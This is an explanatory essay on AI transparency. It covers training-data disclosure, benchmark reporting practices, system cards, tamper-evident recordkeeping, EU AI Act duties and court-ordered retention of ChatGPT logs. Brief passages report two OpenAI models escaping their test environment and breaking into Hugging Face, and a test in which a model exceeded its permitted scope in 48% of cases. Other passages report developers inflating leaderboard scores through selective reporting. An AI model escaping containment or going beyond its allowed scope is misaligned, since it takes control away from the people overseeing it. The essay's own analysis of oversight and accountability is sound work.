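A description can answer questions about a dataset as a whole, but a person asking about one item usually needs membership access. The laws in California and the European Union require descriptions, although supporters of these laws often want to help individual creators and people worried about their privacy. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a policy's goals and the disclosures it requires the **specification gap**. When they wrote in January 2026, no policy required membership access. A developer could therefore comply fully with a disclosure law without the illustrator learning whether her work is in the dataset, and stricter enforcement of the same law would not help her.

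Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the gap: lawmakers could require more disclosure, or researchers could find ways to verify claims about data without revealing so much of it. A third option is to stop relying on disclosure for some of these aims. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give extra weight to examples from a group that appears rarely. Someone worried about bias may therefore learn more by testing the model than by examining its training data.

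The table also somewhat overstates the value of the developer's disclosures, since a statement that it removed test questions reassures only readers who believe it. Lawmakers can vary who may search the dataset as well as how much the developer discloses. A regulator could run membership searches on behalf of artists, or the developer could limit them to people who show they own the work. Either arrangement would answer the illustrator's question while making it harder for competitors to map the dataset.

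### An openly documented model

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) shows how much a developer can disclose if it plans to from the beginning. Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and their partners. The team trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1,811 languages. It released the parameters, the training code, the tests, the scripts for reproducing the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor can compare checkpoints from before and after a change in the mix of data to study how the change affected the model.

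The team used only openly available data for pre-training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and the team honoured the requests in place in January 2025 even for pages collected years earlier. This is more respectful than using every old copy, but it is not the same as getting permission, because the text stays in unless the site's owner objects. A writer who publishes on someone else's site usually has no control over its robots.txt file.

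Apertus also shows why disclosure can matter more as developers reduce copying. Its developers trained it with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the learning signal so that the model is less able to reproduce a passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this method suppressed verbatim copying even of passages repeated 128 times during training. Writers may welcome that, but it also removes one clue outsiders could use to tell whether their work was in the training data. With Apertus, they can check the training data directly.

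Despite this openness, Apertus was competitive for its size. In the team's tests, it rivalled or beat several models whose developers had released the parameters but not the data. Apertus is weaker evidence about what the biggest companies could do. Public institutions built it, with no commercial product to protect, and they used at most 4,096 chips, while the largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands. The team also avoided much of the data that is hardest to publish, such as private conversations with users.

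### Synthetic data and user data

In documentation that Open Future quotes, the French developer Mistral acknowledges using synthetic data and its users' inputs and outputs. Each type of data creates problems that a longer list of sources would not solve.

Suppose the image company trained its new generator entirely on pictures from an older one. A search of the new dataset could correctly show that the illustrator's picture was absent, even if the older generator had learned from it. She would need to find out which model made the synthetic pictures and then ask its developer the same question. That developer may be a competitor whose terms forbid training on its model's outputs, in which case naming the model could amount to admitting a breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model that its makers licensed for commercial use after training it on OpenAI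 outputs with terms that prohibited this. In their audit, 45% of the datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms were synthetic, compared with less than 14% of the others.

Privacy is the main obstacle to disclosing user data. A company cannot responsibly publish millions of private conversations, and even a membership search, which checks whether a particular text is in the data, could do harm. An employer might search for a letter and discover that an employee had pasted a complaint about him into a chatbot. The developer would have to restrict searches to the person concerned and verify who was asking. User data also keeps changing as people write new messages and delete old ones. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that their datasheet would need changes for datasets like this, because a description can soon be out of date.

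### A record of reasons

Will Orr, who for *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) interviewed dataset creators about how they work, has a more basic objection. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), he argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers choose which pages to collect. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. He adds that existing documentation makes a messy series of decisions look orderly after the fact.

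An example in Bender and Friedman's paper supports him. Researchers labelled about 19,000 tweets for hate speech. To find the tweets, they gathered search terms from feminist Facebook groups, added others by intuition, and then collected more tweets from some of the people who used those terms most. A program trained on this collection might well miss kinds of abuse that those groups did not encounter. That weakness is much easier to spot in the account of how the researchers chose the tweets than in the tweets themselves.

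Developers of a large language model could not explain why they included each of several billion pages, but they could explain the rules that selected them. For a filter that discards low-quality web pages, a useful record would list the pages the developers used as examples of good quality, the cut-offs they tried, and how each one affected the model's test results. It would also give the share of pages removed in each language, who approved the final version, and when. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using datasheets to record the reasons for smaller decisions of this sort, such as filling gaps in a table with the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete rows.

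Orr's objection is therefore stronger against current practice than against the original formats. Bender and Friedman's format begins with the reasons for selection, and Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting data and answer them as they went along. Timing is still a weakness, since Bender and Friedman advise writing a data statement when the dataset is made but had to reconstruct their own two examples later by talking to the people responsible.

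Not everyone needs to know the developer's reasons for its choices about data. An illustrator can start a copyright claim once she knows that the developer used her picture. But a speaker of a minority language who wants to challenge a quality filter needs to know why the developer used it, and needs enough access to the data to check that it worked as described.

A company can embellish its reasons for using training data more easily than a list of that data, especially when it is writing for the public. A developer is unlikely to say in a datasheet that it took pirated books to avoid a "slog", the explanation that Judge Alsup quoted in the Anthropic case. An inspector who can read staff messages from when the decision was made will probably get a more candid account than any published summary.

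## What developers can disclose about performance

A test score such as "80% correct" means little until the reader knows which questions the developer asked, how it asked them, and how many other scores it left out. The score alone seems much easier to publish than training data because it contains no one's book or private conversation, and a high score is good advertising.

### Model cards and results by group

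In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a document in which a developer gives a model's version and intended uses, explains how the model was tested, and reports the results. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group of people for which the model might perform differently, and for combinations of groups.

The *Gender Shades* audit of gender-guessing programs shows why combinations of gender and skin type matter. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of all faces in the audit, 20.3% of women's faces and 22.4% of darker-skinned people's faces. Only splitting the results by both gender and skin type shows that the error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires breakdowns of this kind.

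The overall figure also depends on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up about 21% of the faces. If they had made up 5%, with the other groups in the same proportions to each other, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 7.5%, even though the program would have been just as bad at classifying them. A company could therefore report a better score by testing on a different mix of faces, without improving the program.

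### What a score needs beside it

Suppose a developer announces that its language model scored 80% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. A reader needs several other facts to interpret that score.

| What the developer should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Test set and version | The score may come from an easier part of the test or an old edition |
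| Prompts | Different instructions or worked examples can change the answers |
| Tools and surrounding software | A model with web search or a memory may do much better than the same model without them |
| Attempts per task | The developer may have counted the best of many tries |
| Scoring rule | Readers may not know whether partial answers earned credit, or whether a person or another model did the marking |
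| Uncertainty | A small lead over a rival may be luck |
| Checks for contamination | The model may have seen the questions in training |

Even the name of the test can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to results from the company Artificial Analysis. The figure is the model's accuracy on part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test.

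The number of attempts allowed per problem can greatly change a model's score. A model with a 30% chance of solving any given problem will score about 30% with one try at each. With ten independent tries, it will score about 97% if the developer counts a problem as solved when any try succeeds. The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can test each answer, but not to a patient who asks a medical question once.

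Readers need to know how many questions a test contained to judge the uncertainty of a score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side, from about 76% to 84%, would usually contain the score the model would get on unlimited similar questions. Another model that scored 82% on a different 500 questions of the same kind might be no better, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points.

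If two models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise result than comparing their overall scores. Outsiders can do this only if the developers publish the individual answers. Breaking results down by group also requires larger tests. With the 1,270 faces in *Gender Shades*, IBM's overall error rate had a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Only about 270 of those faces belonged to darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them had a standard error of 2.9 points. The standard error accounts only for chance in which questions or faces were included, not for mistakes in the answer key or questions the model has seen before.

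### Contamination

Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending to cheat. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that researchers post tests online, where crawlers collect them. Many tests also borrow from sources that developers already train on, such as Wikipedia. Researchers who test a model through its developer's online service also send the developer the questions, which the developer may store and use to train a later model.

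Readers can easily calculate a model's score on the questions that weren't in its training data if the developer discloses the overall score *s*, the share *c* of questions that were in the training data, and the model's score *m* on those questions. The score on the rest is (*s* − *cm*)/(1 − *c*). For example, if a model got 400 of 500 questions right (80%), including 49 of the 50 that were in its training data (98%), it got 351 of the other 450 right (78%). If 40% of the questions had been in the training data instead of 10%, the same overall score and the same 98% on those questions would mean a score of only 68% on the rest.

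A reader needs both *c* and *m* to make this correction, so a statement that contamination was "about 10%" is not enough. The lower figure doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, because the questions in the training data may have been easier.

Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers to find out how many disclosed such overlap. All 30 developers had published results on public tests. The researchers searched papers, technical reports and company websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". A model passed if its developer had released the training data, or had published overlap figures with a clear description of the method. The researchers wrote to every developer whose model failed and gave it until September 2024 to correct their findings or add information.

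Only nine models passed, four because their training data was open and five because their developers (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published enough about their checks. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft were among the 20 developers that had published no analysis.

Zhang and colleagues set a low standard, since they did not judge whether a developer's method was sound. GPT-4 met it, for example. OpenAI had claimed that the model's results on programming problems from the website Codeforces were free of contamination, but a later test found that it solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but a drop from 100% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. A published overlap check can be wrong, but publishing the method at least gives critics something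 specific to challenge.

Test makers can also try to keep their questions out of training data. They can keep the test private, but then the public has to trust one organisation's view of whether the test is sound. They can write new questions regularly, which costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Some put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find and remove those files, but this fails when someone copies the questions without the string.

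### One model, two scores

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. A program called a harness shows the model each screen and passes its moves to the game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

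The two harnesses differ mostly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup for about $26,100 and 99.9% in the adapted one for about $18,800. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

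The setup can also change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% in the standard setup, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's general results table lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably both from adapted setups. Two people who each saw only one of these pairs of scores would reach opposite conclusions about which model was better.

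OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed in July 2026 about how to run the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. A customer who will run the model with OpenAI's settings wants to know how well that combination works. Someone comparing several companies' models may prefer a common setup, although it can suit some models better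 than others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and did not name the setup in that sentence. The Next Web found that this figure then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in its own coverage, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in one model generation, but about 37 points of the advertised score came from the change of setup.

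Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the test set, the attempts allowed and the scoring rule. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as a human benchmark, so a model that solved every game with many wasted moves would score lower. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, note that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games but 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which developers cannot freely study. Their own harness reached about 99% on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed any game with a score below 80, and the team kept the higher result. Because they published this rule, readers can tell that the 99% combines results from two models and includes second attempts at games with low first scores.

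### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can describe every published score accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out other scores. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

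Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues also collected a sample of comparisons to look for models that companies were testing under private names. Meta had tested 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Chatbot Arena let companies withhold the scores of variants they decided not to release. It had not announced this policy, and the researchers found no academic laboratory using it.

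A company gains from this arrangement even if its variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on which users happened to vote, so the highest of several scores will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points too high by chance.

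Real variants differ, which gives the company more to choose from. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. The paper also reports a simulation, but its results are hard to use because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another gives about 50 points from 20.

Testing on the site also gives a company examples of what the site's users ask. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited. A developer can in effect train a model for the test this way, and a check for exact copies of test questions might find no contamination.

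Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organisers that they rarely showed its model. The researchers disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site. But they could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not show how much Meta gained. They recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time.

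A developer could follow the same principle in its own reports by stating how many variants it tested and which benchmarks it tried but left out. Developers rarely disclose this in launch announcements. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it chose graphs that made the model look good, as developers always do, and that some graphs showed only OpenAI's models.

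### System cards and what they leave out

The largest developers now publish documents, usually called system cards, that are much longer than the original model card. California and some other jurisdictions require safety reports of this general kind. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers the company's internal use of the model and whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also covers the model's ability to speed up AI research, its safeguards, and how well they resist jailbreaks.

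The 2019 model card format has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. Developers have begun to report some of the same benchmarks, which makes their cards easier to compare. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included results from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

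*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a review of published system cards, found that most describe the model but give little detail about the rest of the system. They leave out, for example, how the system checks who is using it, how long it keeps logs, whether its other software is up to date, and how it limits the number of requests. A company that plans to connect a chatbot to its customer records may care more about these details than another benchmark. The review also found that few cards record what happened after release, such as failures and the developer's repairs.

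Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, test software and contributors. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum length of an answer. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. For tests of AI agents, where the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the setup matters most, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

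For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and someone else. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Zero probably understates what developers have published, because the records may miss settings given in long PDFs, though a reader who has to search hundreds of pages for a setting is not much better off.

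For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of the 181 groups. Different prompts or harnesses could explain these gaps without anyone having reported a false score, but most of the settings are missing, so a reader cannot tell.

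### Performance after release

All these results come from tests, and people use models differently than testers do. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that user feedback was mostly negative. He relies on his own experience and reactions he collected, which are weaker evidence than a survey. But his account fits the way benchmarks work, since a benchmark normally includes a statement of the task, which a hurried customer may not provide.

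A developer can measure errors in use by having qualified people check a random sample of real conversations for mistakes, with suitable privacy protections. If they find serious mistakes in 60 of 2,000 conversations, the error rate is 3%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The developer should publish the same details as for a benchmark, including the model version, the dates and the rules for judging mistakes. It should also break the results down by language and type of task, because a 3% average could result from error rates of 2% in English and 15% in Welsh.

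Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. If a developer received 40 reports of wrong medical advice in May and 80 in June, its product may have gotten worse, or it may have twice as many users. People also cannot report mistakes they never notice. Reports are still the best way to find rare and serious failures, which a sample of 2,000 conversations will probably miss. A useful incident report would include what happened, which version was running, how many people it affected and what the developer changed. It would also include the number of uses in the period, so readers can calculate a rate.

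An incident can also lead to a new test. After what it calls "the Hugging Face incident", OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This gives readers a clear comparison between versions on a matter of public interest, but the 0% is more reassuring if the test included many cases, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure.

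A model's average score can rise between versions even as the model gets worse for some users. Suppose an update lifts the score from 80% to 82% on the 500-question test. The model may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or gained 35 and lost 25. If all 25 losses are on questions about Polish tax law, the update has made the model worse for a Polish accountant. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends "living" system cards that record updates and repaired faults across releases, like software change logs. To be useful to the accountant, such a card would need to list the kinds of task on which the new version does worse.

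Developers cannot compile all of this alone, because often only the deployer learns whether an answer was right. When a bank uses a model to help decide on loans, the developer may see the application and the model's recommendation, but only the bank learns, two years later, whether the borrower repaid. The developer can report an error rate only if its contracts require banks to send back the outcomes. Even the bank's figures will be incomplete, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

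## What records must be kept, and how they are protected from alteration

A bank can compare a model's recommendation with what the borrower did two years later only if someone kept the recommendation. Likewise, a developer can disclose to a court or a customer only what it recorded at the time or can still work out.

Records matter most for events that happen only once. A developer that loses its test results can rerun the test if it kept the model. But without a record of the meeting at which a manager read those results and released the model anyway, the only evidence may be the memories of the people in the room, who forget, change jobs and have reasons to remember it favorably.

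### From data to incidents

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on old job applications and recruiters' decisions, then sells it as a program that ranks applicants. In March, an employer's copy ranks a 58-year-old engineer near the bottom, and she suspects her age counted against her.

Her lawyer could use acquisition records, such as contracts, licences and download logs, to find out whose applications the company used and on what terms. If the applications all came from a firm that rarely hired anyone over 50, that is a plausible source of the bias. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) points out that developers and data suppliers hold the evidence of use in copyright disputes. These records can also help the developer. After the Anthropic ruling, a company that bought the books it trained on would want to keep the receipts as proof of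 purchase.

The lawyer would also want to know what data the company discarded. A rule that discards CVs longer than four pages would remove many people with long careers, even if its author never thought about age. To find such a rule, an expert needs the filtering code, its settings, and labelled versions of the dataset from before and after filtering. Keeping all the discarded material may be impractical, but a count of removals by reason and a random sample of what was removed would probably be enough.

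A record of the training run connects a dataset to a model by listing the starting model, the dataset version, the settings, the dates and the output file. An expert can use it to establish which data shaped the version that ranked the engineer, then retrain without the suspect data and see whether her ranking changes. Retraining rarely reproduces a model exactly, even on the same data, because large runs crash and restart, and thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

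Test records are evidence of what a company knew. Say a test in October finds that the program marks down older applicants, and after some changes it passes in November. A company that files only the November result can later claim that its tests found no problem. Keeping the October result can also help the company, because it shows that the company looked for problems and tried to fix what it found. If the company numbers its tests before they start, much as medical researchers register trials in advance, a missing result leaves a gap in the numbering.

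The release record shows who approved the program, what they had read, who objected and what conditions the approvers set, so it identifies who accepted a known risk. Employers need similar records of their oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what authority that person has to decide, what triggers them to step in, and what happened when the system went wrong.

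The event log covers the engineer's own case. A useful entry gives the time, the model version, the employer's settings, the application, the ranking, and what the recruiter did next. Without that last item, nobody can tell whether the program or a person rejected her.

Incident records would show whether other applicants had complained before March and how the company responded. Where nobody has to report incidents, the authorities learn only what a company chooses to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

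These records are much less useful if they don't refer to each other, however many a company keeps. To trace the engineer's ranking to the four-page rule, her expert needs a log entry that identifies the model version, a training record that identifies the dataset version, and a dataset record that identifies the filter.

### Making a change visible

The company keeps most of these records itself, and some of them are embarrassing. An employee might be tempted to edit October's test result. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash, the kind of short fingerprint that investigators used to find identical files in LAION-5B. Each record's hash is computed from the record together with the hash before it:

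h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. This example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The records are the fault counts from five monthly tests, August to December, and the chain starts from h(0) = 500. Someone later changes October's count from 48 to 8.

| Test | Original record | Original hash | Record after the edit | Recomputed hash |
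|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August | 12 | 512 | 12 | 512 |
| 2, September | 15 | 599 | 15 | 599 |
| 3, October | 48 | 241 | 8 | 201 |
| 4, November | 14 | 701 | 14 | 421 |
| 5, December | 11 | 918 | 11 | 958 |

October's original hash comes from 7 × 599 + 48 = 4,241, which leaves 241. With the edited record, the sum is 4,201, which leaves 201. November's record is unchanged, but its hash depends on October's, so it changes too, as does December's hash.

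If the employee edits the record and leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will notice. A more careful employee would also replace the last three hashes with 201, 421 and 958, and the file would look consistent. The chain therefore gives little protection against the people who keep it unless someone else holds a copy of a hash. Suppose the company sent December's hash, 918, to an auditor at the end of the year. When she recomputes the chain from the edited file, she gets 958, so she knows that at least one of the five records has changed. If she received a hash every month, she can also see that September's still matches and October's doesn't, which points to the third record.

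The toy function is far too weak for real use. The employee could hide the edit by also changing November's record from 14 to 294, since 7 × 201 + 294 = 1,701, which restores November's hash to 701. Standard functions such as SHA-256 have 2^256 possible outputs and are designed to make finding such a substitute computationally infeasible. The auditor also learns almost nothing about a record from its real hash, provided the company adds a long random string to each record before hashing it. Without that string, she could try every plausible number of faults until one matched.

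A hash chain shows that a record has not changed since an outsider received the hash, but not that the record was true. If the tester had typed 8 in October, every hash would still match. The chain also cannot include a test that nobody entered, and an auditor who last received a hash in October would not notice if the company deleted the November and December records. The best defence against a false entry is a second source that the same person doesn't control. For example, a large test uses computing time, so it should also appear on a cloud provider's invoice.

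The same mathematics can protect a decision rule. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that an organisation publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule before applying it. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the rule from outsiders and prevents the organisation from swapping it later. The organisation can then show that a particular decision followed the committed rule by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. An employer could commit to a version of the ranking program before applications open and later prove that it used that version. The engineer would then know that she was ranked by the same rule as everyone else, though the rule might still be unfair.

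### What stockbrokers have to keep

American stockbrokers have worked under detailed recordkeeping rules for decades. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records a firm must make. For each customer order, these records include the terms, the account, the time the firm received the order, the price and the people responsible. Firms must also record orders they never carried out. The rough equivalent for AI would be recording failed tests.

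Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep ledgers for six years and order records and business communications for three, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two years. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 it also allowed ordinary storage, provided the firm keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion and can re-create the original record.

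These rules still depend on people using the official channels. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm admitted that employees, including senior supervisors, had discussed business by WhatsApp, text message and personal email, and that it had not kept the messages. It paid the SEC $125 million. Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to prove what they contained. This helps regulators considerably, because the contents of a lost record are usually impossible to prove.

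### The European rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require recordkeeping for high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and some credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act has separate documentation requirements for general-purpose models. It calls a system's developer the "provider".

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
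|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | See Article 18 |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the documentation available to the authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
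| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |

The technical documentation must show that the system complies with the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the documentation's required contents, including test logs and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". That wording seems to cover the failed October test, although a company might argue that the test concerned an earlier version, not the system it sold. The ten-year duty also covers quality management documents and any decisions by outside certifiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

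The rules on logs are looser. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A hiring program's logs need only capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system. The provider must decide which events those are, and might leave out what the recruiter did after seeing the program's output.

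Six months is also a rather short time to keep logs. It is the minimum for providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The actual period must suit the system's purpose, and data protection law can override it. An applicant who starts to suspect discrimination after ten months may find that the log of her case has been deleted, even though the general documentation is kept for years. Under Regulation B, American lenders must keep most consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. Unlike the SEC's rules, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 don't mention protecting records from alteration, although the Act has a separate cybersecurity requirement.

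None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For uses such as hiring and credit, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

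The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. It changed Article 11 to let small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified documentation form. For AI in regulated products, the European Union also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it may limit providers' duties because sector laws offer equivalent protection. Those limits can apply to documentation and providers' logs, but not to deployers' duties under Article 26.

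These duties may never apply to older systems. If the company sold its first copy of the ranking program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting them until it significantly changes it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. AI companies update their products constantly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

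### Chat logs and the right to delete

Chatbot logs include what users told the chatbot, which can include personal data. European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Those limits are hard to reconcile with keeping logs as evidence for disputes that have not yet started.

In their copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other news organisations wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users, which only the users' conversations could provide. OpenAI normally deleted user content after 30 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not told her whether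 it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI*, then ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

The order affected many people. In 2024 OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests and completed 98% of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang rejected the request for reconsideration within days. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using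 ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

People delete chats for many reasons, and the judge's inference is not evidence about any particular user. But even a modest difference in how often users delete infringing chats and other chats would distort the evidence. If users deleted half of the infringing chats and a tenth of the rest, the surviving logs would understate the infringement rate by about 44%.

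OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to go on saving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed.

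The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts. He concluded that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

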